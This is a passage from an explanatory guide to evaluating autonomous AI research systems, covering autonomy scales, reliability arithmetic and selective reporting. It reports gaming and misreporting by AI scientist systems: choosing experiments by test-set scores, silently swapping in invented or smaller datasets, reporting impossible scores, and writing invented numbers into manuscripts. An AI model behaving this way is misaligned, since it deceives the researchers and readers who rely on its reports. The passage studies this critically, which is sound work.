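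Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, use similar levels but also describe a scale that rates hardware and software separately. A laboratory needs at least a 2 out of 3 on both to reach Level 4, and a 3 on both to reach Level 5. Separate ratings make it clear when a laboratory has impressive robots but people make the decisions. They consider software autonomy more important for science, because laboratory robots almost never do anything that a person couldn't.

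King published an autonomy scale for AI scientists in August 2026. At Level 3, the system works in a closed loop on a question that people have defined. At Level 4, it raises its own smaller questions within a broad field chosen by people, and at Level 5 it also identifies which problems are important. King wants authors to report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and scientific significance, because a Level 3 system may make an important discovery and a Level 5 system may produce nonsense.

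The scales define their top level differently. A system that takes a goal from a person and does everything else is at Level 5 on Beal and Rogers's scale and on Tobias and Wahab's, but at Level 4 on King's. Ratings of A-Lab also differ. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* places it at Level 5, while Tobias and Wahab place it at Level 4 and write that nobody has reached Level 5. By King's definitions, A-Lab would be at Level 3 because its software chose recipes for targets it had been given.

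Another example is a mobile robot that carried out 688 experiments in eight days in a chemistry laboratory in 2020. Tobias and Wahab rate it at Level 3, but *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts it at the fourth of five levels. The second scale gives a higher rating for automating a whole workflow, while Tobias and Wahab's Level 4 also requires the system to revise hypotheses. This robot searched for better results without any model of chemical theory.

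Scales of autonomy also disagree about software-only systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* places The AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers, at the fourth level of a scale from 0 to 5 because its results feed into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4 and gives The AI Scientist as an example of Level 2, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", because people must still check its output.

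Two people using the same scale may still rate a system's autonomy differently. When a second reader rated ten systems for *Autonomous Research Agents*, the two readers agreed on the autonomy level only half the time. The first had read the full papers and the second only the abstracts, so some of the disagreement probably reflects what abstracts leave out. A rating based only on an abstract may therefore be unreliable.

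A single level also hides differences within a project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a language model for mathematics and web search, rates how much AI could do by itself in each part of its team's own development work. The ratings range from Level 2 to Level 4, with more scope for autonomy in operational tasks than in design. The paper concludes that autonomy is better described task by task.

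Most of the scales barely cover breakdowns. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) is an exception, because its top level requires a system to recover from failures as well as pursue long projects. On its scale, a system does not reach the top level just because a language model wrote the plan.

### Making a stage table

A reader can avoid most of these arguments by using the methods section and the supplement to list the steps of the research cycle and mark each one as machine, human or shared. If a paper doesn't mention who did a step, the entry should be "not stated", because authors are more likely to leave out routine human work than an achievement by the machine. Work that people did before the run, such as building a database or choosing the ingredients, belongs in a separate note.

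The next step is to count interventions, meaning anything a person does during the run that changes what happens next, such as fixing a fault, discarding a result or choosing among candidates. Routine restocking doesn't change the direction of the work, but the run would stop without it, so it belongs in a separate count. Dividing interventions by the number of experiments makes runs comparable. Three interventions in 20 experiments is 15 per hundred, while three in 350 is less than one per hundred.

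Published papers usually contain enough information to fill in the table but not to do the count. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 working systems. Of these, 21 disclosed at least one point where people were involved, but only nine released the execution records or random seeds that an outsider would need to reconstruct a run.

Two well-known systems show how the method works. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) described Adam, the robot that studied yeast genes. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) described Coscientist, a chemistry system from Carnegie Mellon University that is unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist. Coscientist did several tasks, and the table covers the one closest to ordinary laboratory chemistry.

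| Stage | Adam | Coscientist, coupling reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Human | Human |
| Form a hypothesis | Machine, using a model of yeast that people built | None needed, since chemists already knew the reactions |
| Design the experiment | Machine | Machine, using ingredients that people supplied |
| Carry it out | Machine, with a technician to restock and remove waste | Shared: a robot handled the liquids and people moved the plates |
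| Measure the outcome | Machine | Not stated |
| Interpret it | Shared | Not stated |
| Decide what to do next | Machine, within the model | Not tested on this task |
| Write up the results | Shared: software logged each step and people wrote the paper | Human |

### Adam and the yeast genes

Biologists knew that an enzyme must drive each of certain chemical reactions in yeast, but did not know which gene encoded it. Adam's software looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms and searched yeast for similar ones. For each candidate gene, it predicted that yeast without the gene would grow differently from normal yeast when given certain nutrients. Robots grew yeast with and without the gene side by side, and instruments tracked growth by measuring how cloudy the liquid became. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes this way, taking more than 6.6 million measurements.

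King, Rowland and colleagues wrote that "no human intellectual intervention is necessary" to run these cycles once the system is in place. That leaves out a lot of preparation, in which people built a logical model of yeast covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemical compounds and wrote the software that generated hypotheses from it. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) adds that the team corrected the model by hand wherever they noticed conflicts, before the software began to form hypotheses.

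Adam could run for a few days without help, but *The Automation of Science* describes the robot's hardware and software as "brittle" and advises having a technician nearby. A typical experiment took four days, so the unattended period covered roughly one round. The paper does not report how many times the technician had to step in.

People also did much of the judging. By Adam's statistics, 18 of the 20 hypotheses passed the usual threshold for significance. The researchers then searched the literature and found strong earlier evidence for six of the 20, including five of the 18. These genes had been treated as unknown because Adam's database was incomplete. Another of the 18 was probably a mistake. The gene helps regulate yeast's metabolism, which could explain the change in growth, but Adam's model did not include that kind of regulation. Removing the five with earlier evidence and the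 probable mistake from the 18 leaves the 12 new findings that the paper reports.

Adam's evidence was indirect, since many things can alter how yeast grows. The researchers therefore purified the proteins from three of the genes and tested them by hand, and all three worked as Adam had predicted. One of these genes already had support in the literature, so people had directly tested only two of the 12 new findings.

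The University of Cambridge's news release, *Rusty C3PO* (2009), was much less cautious, describing Adam as a computer system that "fully automates the scientific process". It also said that manual experiments had confirmed Adam's hypotheses as "both novel and correct", although the team had tested three of the 20 hypotheses and found that six of the 20 were not novel. Adam did form hypotheses, choose experiments and run them, which was a real advance. But the release also implied that Adam could work unattended and judge results reliably, which the paper had not shown.

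Preparation has become easier since 2009 because language models can connect to laboratory software and read its manuals. King writes that this has reduced the need for specially written programs. People still set the limits within which the software works.

### Coscientist and the coupling reactions

Coscientist used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, to turn a typed request into laboratory work. It could search the web, read equipment manuals, write code and send instructions to a robot that dispenses liquids. The abstract of the Coscientist paper uses both "autonomously" and "(semi-)autonomous" to describe what the system did.

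In the main chemical test, Boiko and colleagues asked Coscientist to carry out two coupling reactions, which join two carbon-based fragments into a larger molecule. Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose suitable ingredients from those provided, worked out the quantities and wrote a program for the robot. The program contained an incorrect command, which Coscientist fixed after consulting the manual. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction.

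Boiko and colleagues state that the setup was not fully automated, because people moved the sample plates, but that "no human decision-making was involved". This disclosure is clear and useful, but it applies only to this task, and they don't say how many times people moved the plates. In a simpler test, Coscientist had to work out which wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It succeeded only after a person prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light, which counts as an intervention.

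In a third test, Boiko and colleagues examined whether Coscientist could learn from results, without any laboratory work. They used two published collections of reactions in which other chemists had already measured every combination of conditions. Coscientist picked a combination, received the recorded result and picked again, for up to 20 rounds, and its choices improved. The paper therefore contains good evidence that the system could direct a robot and that it could use results to choose better conditions, but the system did not run a reaction, learn from the outcome and choose the next reaction in any of the tests.

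Readers can easily mistake these separate results for the work of one more capable system. King's survey lists Coscientist's laboratory automation as "Full", even though people carried the plates. OpenAI and Ginkgo's 2026 work with GPT-5 later automated that step. Models have also improved so much since GPT-4 that Coscientist's need for a hint in 2023 doesn't show what current models can do.

### The arithmetic of long runs

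A system that completes a short run without help may still be unlikely to complete a long one. Suppose that a campaign has *n* steps in a row, that each works with probability *p*, and that any failure requires a person. If failures are independent, the chance of finishing without help is

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

If each step is 98% reliable, a 50-step campaign has a 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, chance of finishing unaided. On average, one step in every 50 will fail. The table shows how quickly the chance of finishing unaided falls as the run gets longer.

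| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A ten-step demonstration would probably succeed at any of these reliabilities, so its success is weak evidence for one over another. Even a system that worked only 74% of the time at each step would complete all ten steps about once in 20 tries. To rule out reliability below 98% with the usual 95% confidence, researchers would need about 149 consecutive successful steps, since 0.98<sup>149</sup> is just under 0.05. To rule out reliability below 99.9%, they would need about 3,000.

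Publishing only the best run weakens the evidence further. If each step has a 98% chance of working without help, a team that tries the 50-step campaign three times has a 74% chance of completing it at least once without help.

Real laboratories differ from this simple model. Some faults appear only with time. An ingredient in Volk and Abolhasani's reactor spoiled after two days, which a one-day demonstration would not have revealed, however many steps it contained. Failures can also go unnoticed, so a run can finish without help and still produce poor data. When Coscientist ran a caffeine sample through an instrument at a remote cloud laboratory, the code worked, but the machine injected an air bubble along with the sample.

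Other differences favour the machine. In many laboratories a failed step spoils one sample and the rest of the work carries on, so a system with 98% reliability may lose only 2% of its samples. Software can also fix some faults, as Coscientist did with its incorrect command. If a system with 98% reliability recovers from nine out of ten failures, only 0.2% of steps need a person, and the chance of completing 50 steps unaided rises from 36% to about 90%. Better recovery could therefore lengthen unattended runs quickly, even if the robots fail just as often.

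*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap from a network of researchers, argues that the gap between what these systems can propose and what people can trust now limits the field more than the models' capability does. The arithmetic supports this for physical work, where even a brilliant plan works only if every step succeeds. To show long-term autonomy, a paper should report the length of every run, the number of failures and how many the system fixed without help.

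### When people help by choice

Human help in a demonstration doesn't prove that the system needed it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from the system's capability. The same software can ask for approval at every step or at none. King makes a similar point about laboratories, where safety or the law may require close supervision of a highly capable system.

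Shared facilities have strong reasons to keep people involved. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* discusses large x-ray and neutron sources, where a visiting team may get only 48 to 96 hours on an instrument, and a wrong movement could damage the instrument or destroy a unique sample. The paper describes full autonomy there as "an unacceptable operational risk" and recommends systems whose decisions a person can veto. Canty and colleagues also report that some groups deploy self-driving laboratories cautiously to reduce risk.

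Cost can matter as much as safety. Sparkes and colleagues wrote in 2010 that robots like Adam were not yet cost-effective compared with human scientists. A team building a first demonstration may sensibly ask a student to carry a plate across the room instead of spending months and much of the budget on a robotic arm. Readers who mistake that manual step for a limit of the technology will underestimate how fast a well-funded laboratory could automate it.

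This argument is a good reason not to assume that the system needed the human help it received, but it can't establish that the system would have succeeded alone. Records of what the helpers did can often resolve the question. If a person had to approve every experiment and approved 149 in a row without changing any, the approvals were probably a precaution. If the person changed one in ten, the system depended on that person. Researchers can also repeat part of the run without the help, using harmless materials if safety is the concern.

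People helped in the two historical cases for different reasons. Adam had a technician because the machine broke down. People moved Coscientist's plates in 2023, probably to save the cost of a robotic arm, since Adam's arms were already moving plates between instruments in 2009. The hint about colours is harder to explain by cost or safety, because it helped with the reasoning that the test was meant to measure.

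## Checking how many attempts failed

Demonstration papers mostly describe what worked. To judge how often a system works, a reader also needs the total number of attempts. The A-Lab team published this number, so outsiders know that only 30% of the lab's recipes produced their target. Without it, a system that usually fails can look as good as one that usually succeeds, because the developers can keep running it until something works.

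### How failures drop out of a paper

Sometimes a run crashes or produces something dull, and the team rewrites the prompt, tries again, and reports only the second run. In other cases the system produces a large batch of outputs and people choose the best ones to publish. Developers may also check only the findings they plan to showcase, so nobody knows how many of the others are wrong.

A team can also decide what counts as success after seeing the results. Suppose software searches for a stronger alloy and finds none, but one sample resists rust unusually well. The team may honestly report the rust resistance as a discovery. But it would have reported an unusual result in any of a dozen properties, so this one is weaker evidence than it seems.

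### The best of many runs

If each run succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A system that succeeds one time in ten has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of succeeding at least once in 20 runs.

| Success rate per run | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
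| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The same calculation applies to false alarms. At the usual statistical threshold, a test of an effect that doesn't exist gives a "significant" result about 5% of the time. So software that tests 20 worthless ideas has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to work, unless it uses a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests.

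A system with a low success rate can still be useful. If an attempt costs $15 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $150 on average, which is cheap for most research. But if an expert needs a day to check each output, finding each success also takes ten days of the expert's time on average. Picking the best of many outputs is harmless when a reliable, easily run test identifies the successes, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof, but it is much riskier when people pick whatever looks most convincing.

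### Reconstructing a denominator

Readers can often estimate the number of attempts even when a paper doesn't state it. In the methods section, words such as "selected", "representative", "preliminary" and "data not shown" usually mean that a larger set exists. Supplements may list every attempt, or print prompts that mention earlier ones. A code repository may contain a numbered folder for each run, and gaps in the numbering suggest that someone removed some.

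Spending can also help show how many attempts a team made. If a team reports $600 in language model fees and one run uses about $15 worth of tokens (the pieces of text by which companies charge), the fees would cover about 40 runs. In a laboratory, dividing the amount of a reagent used by the amount each experiment needs gives a similar estimate. These estimates are upper limits on the number of full runs, since some of the money or material may have gone on testing the equipment. If an estimate is far higher than the number of reported runs, that is a reason to ask the team what happened to the rest.

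### The AI Scientist, from 204 ideas to one workshop paper

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners were fairly open about their numbers when they introduced The AI Scientist. In this system, a language model proposes changes to a template, a small working experiment that people supply. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, tried it on three machine learning topics with four language models. These are their counts for one topic, diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

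| Language model | Ideas | Labelled novel by the model itself | Experiments completed | Papers finished | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 51 | 49 | 38 | 38 | 3.82 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 41 | 17 | 16 | 3.70 | 5 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 42 | 32 | 31 | 3.32 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 31 | 21 | 21 | 2.30 | 3 |
| All four | 204 | 163 | 108 | 106 | | |

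About half of the ideas became papers. The developers selected ten papers to present in full. Four of these were on diffusion models and scored between 3 and 5, so the developers did not simply choose the highest-scoring papers.

The scores came from the team's own automated reviewer, on a scale where the average paper accepted by a leading conference gets about 6. According to the abstract, the system "can produce papers that exceed the acceptance threshold" of such a conference, as judged by this reviewer. On diffusion models, only the top of the batch did so, and the average score was well below the threshold. In a test on 500 human-written papers, the reviewer accepted 31% of those the conference had rejected. A high score for one of 106 papers may therefore reflect the reviewer's errors as much as the paper's quality.

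According to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*, the team submitted three manuscripts written by the second version for human review at a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and the workshop accepted one. Sakana AI describes the accepted paper as the first fully AI-generated paper to pass rigorous human peer review. None of the three met the main conference's standard.

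One acceptance in three submissions is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed, because it is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 1% to 91% at 95% confidence. The system's record is one in three only if it wrote no other manuscripts. If people picked the three as the best of 30, the system had one acceptance from 30 manuscripts, though some of the other 27 might also have been accepted if submitted.

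*Nature* published a full account of the system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, in March 2026. The journal's reviewers approved the developers' description of the system, not the papers that the system wrote. A reader who hears that "The AI Scientist was published in *Nature*" could easily confuse the two.

### An independent test

For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of the AI Scientist themselves. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They supplied two starting ideas, as the system requires, and it generated ten more.

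When Beel and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4o, five of the 12 experiments failed because the system could not fix errors in its own code. All five were among the ten ideas it had generated itself, so half of those failed. This was no worse than the developers' own results, in which GPT-4o completed experiments for only 17 of the 41 ideas it had labelled novel.

The system labelled all 12 ideas novel, including the two that people had supplied. Several were well known, such as micro-batching, a standard way of splitting training data into small portions. The system judged novelty by searching an online index of papers for keywords and reading up to ten results per search. For one of the supplied ideas, it missed papers that used exactly the same name for the method. In the developers' table, Claude Sonnet 3.5 similarly labelled 49 of its 51 ideas novel.

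Completed experiments could also be wrong. In one, the system was supposed to compare four settings but used the same setting each time. It also failed to rerun the standard method but still reported that the new method was better. Four of the seven finished manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven, but it missed the most serious flaws.

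Beel and colleagues reported that each manuscript cost about $6 and took about three and a half hours of human work, which they considered remarkable. If only the three manuscripts without wrong or invented numbers count, each one cost $14 and took more than eight hours. That is still cheap, though the three were not necessarily good papers. The test covered one small dataset and a model from 2024, so its failure rates don't describe current systems.

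### Kosmos and its seven discoveries

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, analyses data that scientists give it and does no laboratory work. In each cycle it runs up to ten data analyses and literature searches in parallel and adds the results to a shared summary, which it uses to choose the next tasks. The paper *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents seven discoveries, each from a different dataset. The paper and its supplement also show signs of other runs and of human selection.

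| Finding | How the developers class it | What they disclose about other runs or selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled mouse brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Reproduces a study that was unpublished at the time | Earlier runs gave different results |
| Humidity during heating largely determines how well a type of solar cell works | Reproduces a recent preprint | The prompt warns about a calculation that Kosmos "previously" got wrong |
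| Nerve cells' connection counts follow the same kind of distribution in several species | Reproduces a preprint | A repeat with older language models gave the same main results |
| The protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart | New support for an existing finding | Earlier runs gave different results |
| A genetic variant may protect against diabetes through the gene *SSR1* | New support for an existing finding | Earlier runs gave different results |
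| Protein changes in Alzheimer's disease occur in a certain order | New method of analysis | People preferred the report from cycle 8 to the one from cycle 35, and rewrote its titles and summaries |
| Ageing nerve cells lose enzymes that keep a "remove me" signal hidden | New discovery | Five repeat analyses of the same data agreed |

The abstract counts the last four as "novel contributions", but the developers describe only the last as a discovery that no human researcher had made before.

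For three of the findings, Mitchener and colleagues explain that the earlier runs differed because people had prepared the data differently, and add "data not shown". The solar-cell prompt shows that there was at least one more earlier run. The seven discoveries therefore took more than seven attempts, though there may have been good reasons to repeat these analyses, since badly prepared data can mislead anyone. Each run also ends with three or four write-ups, so the seven final runs would have produced between 21 and 28, of which the paper showcases seven.

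### How accurate the statements were

To measure accuracy, the developers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Experts tried to reproduce each data-analysis statement with their own code, without seeing Kosmos's code, and checked literature statements against published papers. The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. Readers can work out the underlying counts from the published percentages, because only one set of counts fits them.

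| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The figure for interpretation comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

The test of interpretation was also lenient. The experts had to assume that the results behind each statement were correct and judge only whether the conclusion followed. But the results may be wrong too. If an interpretation rests on one data analysis, and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that the analysis and the interpretation are both right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%.

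Most conclusions rest on more than one statement. If a report's conclusion needs ten statements to be true, and each has an independent 79.4% chance, then

$$0.794^{10} \approx 0.10$$

so there is only about a 10% chance that all ten are right. A typical Kosmos write-up contains about 25 claims, of which about five would be wrong on average.

The 10% figure assumes that errors are independent, but errors in research tend to come in groups. In one statement that an expert refuted, Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, and a mistake like that can make every statement based on the same numbers wrong. If the ten statements were either all right or all wrong, the chance that all were right would be 79%. The figure for most reports probably lies between 10% and 79%. A conclusion may also hold despite a wrong statement if other evidence supports it, so 10% is not the chance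 that the conclusion is true.

### Where "months of work" comes from

Mitchener and colleagues write that collaborators considered one Kosmos run equal to six months of their own research. They reached this kind of figure in two ways. The first counts what Kosmos did in an average run, 1,500 papers read and 166 data analyses, and assumes that an expert needs 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. At 174 working hours a month, that gives

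$$\frac{1{,}500\times 0.25 + 166\times 2}{174} = \frac{375+332}{174} \approx 4.1\ \text{months}$$

This measures activity rather than progress. An expert who already knows the field wouldn't read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. If 150 papers and 40 analyses were enough, the same formula would give under three weeks of full-time work.

For the second estimate, the developers asked seven academic groups how long it would have taken them to produce the findings of a 20-cycle run. The average answer was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months. This is better evidence because it is based on the findings rather than the number of papers read. But the groups were estimating calendar time under their lab's usual workflow, which can include waiting and other duties. They were also the developers' collaborators, and people who evaluated Kosmos's output are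 among the paper's authors.

Neither estimate subtracts the time people spend preparing the data and checking the results. The developers acknowledge that finding the valuable discoveries in Kosmos's output is "a time-intensive process" that needs experts. "Six months" is an estimate of how long people would take to produce similar findings, so the net saving must be smaller, though one run could still save a laboratory a lot of work.

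### One try against every try

The benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measures how much accuracy falls when a system has to be right every time. It tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. The researchers used repeated answers to estimate how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

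The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of families on average. Requiring every answer to be right also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right. Nearly every model got at least one answer right in almost every family, so a demonstration showing only each model's best answer would hardly distinguish the strongest model from the weakest.

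The results also show that errors were much closer to independent across different versions of a task than across repeated tries at the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If all 16 tries were independent, it would complete about 70% of families (0.978<sup>16</sup>), but it completed 92.4%, mainly because a model that gets a question right once usually gets it right again. Gemini 4 Carbon would have completed 77.4% of families if its success on each version had been unrelated to the others, and it completed 80.5%. By analogy, ten statements from one Kosmos analysis may well be right or wrong together, while errors in ten statements from separate analyses may be independent.

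However, different models often failed on the same version of a question. A second AI checking the first one's work may therefore miss the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated checks.

While writing the benchmark, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions. Most wrong answers involved reading images. This matters more for a robot that inspects samples than for a system like Kosmos, which works mainly with tables of numbers.

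### Faults that the finished paper hides

Like a human researcher, an AI scientist may run many experiments and choose which to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, make this choice. They invented a puzzle so that neither system could have seen the answer in its training data. In the puzzle, a program must work out a hidden rule about rows of coloured shapes.

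Luo and colleagues tested for selection after the fact by giving each system five completed experiments and recording which one it chose as the best. Each experiment had scores on the data used to develop the method and on a test set, which is data held back to measure performance on new examples. Researchers are supposed to choose a method before looking at the test set, because the highest test score among many is partly luck. The team then reversed the order of the test scores, left the other scores unchanged, and had the systems choose again.

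| Experiment chosen, in 200 trials | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, test scores reversed | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on development data | 82% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst on development data | 0% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

Both systems used the test scores to choose among candidates, and The AI Scientist relied on them heavily. The experiment exaggerates the practical effect, because a candidate that does worst in development seldom does best on the test set. But a system that generates hundreds of candidates has many chances to find one that scores well by luck, and its paper would report that score as if it came from a single attempt.

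To check for leakage of the test answers, Luo and colleagues deliberately made 20% or 30% of them wrong, so an honest method could score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of its 20 runs without having looked at the test answers. In these and two other runs, it had replaced the dataset with a smaller or invented one, and some of the finished papers did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs.

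They found no sign that either system deliberately picked flattering metrics, the measures used to score a method, but the choices were often arbitrary. When the instructions listed one of two equally good metrics first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist sometimes ignored both and used its own.

Readers can't easily detect these faults from a paper alone. Luo and colleagues had a language model audit papers from both systems. Half the papers had a given fault, which the researchers had planted in some cases. With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the system's logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so its verdicts would need a human check. The experiments covered two systems from 2025. Newer systems may choose more carefully, but their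 papers would still not show the runs they left out.

### The developers' replies

One defence of unreported failures is that human researchers hide theirs too. Lu and colleagues come close to this argument when they note that their system's paper on diffusion models included the results of every experiment in the run, which they say is unusual for a standard paper. They also released all the papers, run files and logs, so anyone can count the failures. By that standard, the first AI Scientist was more transparent than most human research groups.

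People are inconsistent too, which is a good reason not to compare a machine's complete record with the highlights of human careers. In Humanity's First Exam, people correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried, less than the best models scored on the full set. But a doctoral student may attempt a few dozen experiments in a year, while The AI Scientist could work through 50 ideas in 12 hours, so reporting only the best results can inflate a machine's record far more. Omitting failures is also harder to excuse when a machine runs the experiments, because software can record every attempt automatically. Beel and colleagues recommend publishing those logs, including abandoned runs.

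A paper can report every experiment and still describe the results misleadingly. The diffusion paper that listed all of its experiments called a change from 0.090 to 0.093 a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better on that measure.

Edison's developers argue instead that Kosmos is valuable because its broad search can "reliably uncover true and interesting phenomena", even if it isn't always correct. Each statement in its reports links to the code or paper behind it, which makes checking much easier. This is a reasonable case for a tool that suggests leads to experts. But the claim of reliability needs more evidence, because the developers also say that repeated runs may not arrive at the same discoveries. They could run Kosmos ten times on each of several new datasets, have outside experts check every write-up, and publish how many held up.

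The AI Scientist's developers acknowledge in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that systems like theirs could overload peer review and add noise to the scientific literature. The risk grows if developers rely on journals to filter out weak papers. A group that submits 100 machine-written manuscripts to get ten accepted may pay only $1,500 to produce them, while volunteer reviewers have to read the 90 that fail.

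## Checking the choice of task and the comparison

A full record of attempts shows how often a system succeeded, but not how hard the task was or whether a cheaper method would have done as well. Choosing a task that suits the system can make success likely without dishonesty, and a weak comparison can then make the success look more impressive.

### What makes a task easy

| What makes the task easy | Sign in the paper | Follow-up that would show generality |
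|---|---|---|
| A small search space set by experts | Narrow ranges or a short list of options, with no account of how people chose them | The same search with much wider ranges |
| An outcome that is simple to measure | One instrument gives one number, such as brightness or yield | A task that requires several kinds of measurement to identify the product |
| A well-studied test compound | The compound appears in textbooks or earlier optimisation papers | The same search on several less familiar compounds, chosen in advance |
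| Hardware tuned for one job | Custom-built equipment and only one type of experiment | A second type of experiment, with a record of the time needed to switch |
| A question whose answer is already in print | The authors check the result against a published one | A question that nobody has yet answered |

Experts who set the ranges of conditions to search do part of the search themselves. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes a system that optimised six established types of reaction, each within boundaries set before the automated search began. The formula for the chance of at least one success in many runs shows how much such boundaries can matter. If 0.29% of all possible conditions meet the goal, random choice has an even chance of finding one of them within about 240 experiments. If experts first rule out three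 quarters of the conditions, none of which meet the goal, the share rises to 1.16% and the number of experiments needed falls to about 60 before the software does anything.

Most autonomous laboratories judge a reaction by a single built-in technique, whereas chemists working by hand rarely rely on one measurement, according to *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024). One measurement is enough when the product is known and the goal is only to make more of it, but it may not be enough when the product is uncertain, as the dispute over A-Lab's x-ray scans showed.

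Chemists often optimise a reaction on a single "model" starting material. *Bayesian Optimization for General Reaction Conditions* (2025) calls this common practice and shows the advantage of testing several, since the best conditions for one may work poorly for others. Using a language model is another reason to test unfamiliar compounds. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) concludes from several kinds of optimisation problem that language models are "strong prior exploiters and weak open-ended searchers". A model may therefore do well on a famous reaction because its training covered the chemistry, even if the exact answer was not in its training data.

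The reported duration of an automated experiment can leave out the time spent developing custom hardware. *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis* reports that the mobile robot that ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days took two years to develop. The review describes the robot as versatile, but says most automated synthesis platforms need extensive reconfiguration for a new procedure. Eight days is a fair measure of speed for a laboratory that will keep running similar experiments, but one that changes its task every month also needs to count the time spent adapting the equipment.

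### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Researchers use two ratios to compare a system with a baseline, the method it is supposed to improve on. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, define them in a review of the field. The acceleration factor (AF) measures how much sooner the system reaches a given result, and the enhancement factor (EF) how much better its best result is after a given number of experiments:

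$$AF = \frac{n_{\mathrm{baseline}}}{n_{\mathrm{system}}} \qquad\qquad EF = \frac{y_{\mathrm{system}}}{y_{\mathrm{baseline}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of experiments needed to reach the chosen result, and *y* is the best result so far. If the system's best yield after 30 experiments is 80% and the baseline's is 64%, the enhancement factor is 1.25.

The acceleration factor depends on which result is chosen as the target. In one study that Adesiji and colleagues cite, researchers compared a software search for tough designs of a small structure with a grid of 600 evenly spaced designs. The software reached the grid's best result 18 times faster. When the target was the software's own best result, the factor was 56.

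The enhancement factor depends on the measurement scale. If the system finds a material that survives 60 °C and the baseline finds one that survives 30 °C, the factor is 2 in degrees Celsius but only 1.1 in kelvins, a scale that starts at absolute zero. The factor also can't exceed the ratio of the best possible result to the median one, so a problem where most conditions work fairly well will always give a low factor. Some papers use the same name for the ratio between the numbers of good candidates each method finds. Adesiji and colleagues found values between 1 and 2 for the first kind of factor and as high as 23 for the second, but the two kinds aren't comparable.

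### One result, two speeds

Suppose a system reaches its goal in 40 experiments, while a competent statistical design needs 60 and random choice needs 240. In such a design, a researcher tests a planned spread of conditions, fits a simple equation to the results and then tests the conditions that the equation predicts will work best.

| Method | Experiments needed | System's acceleration factor |
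|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 240 | 240 ÷ 40 = 6 |
| Statistical design | 60 | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 |
| The system | 40 | |

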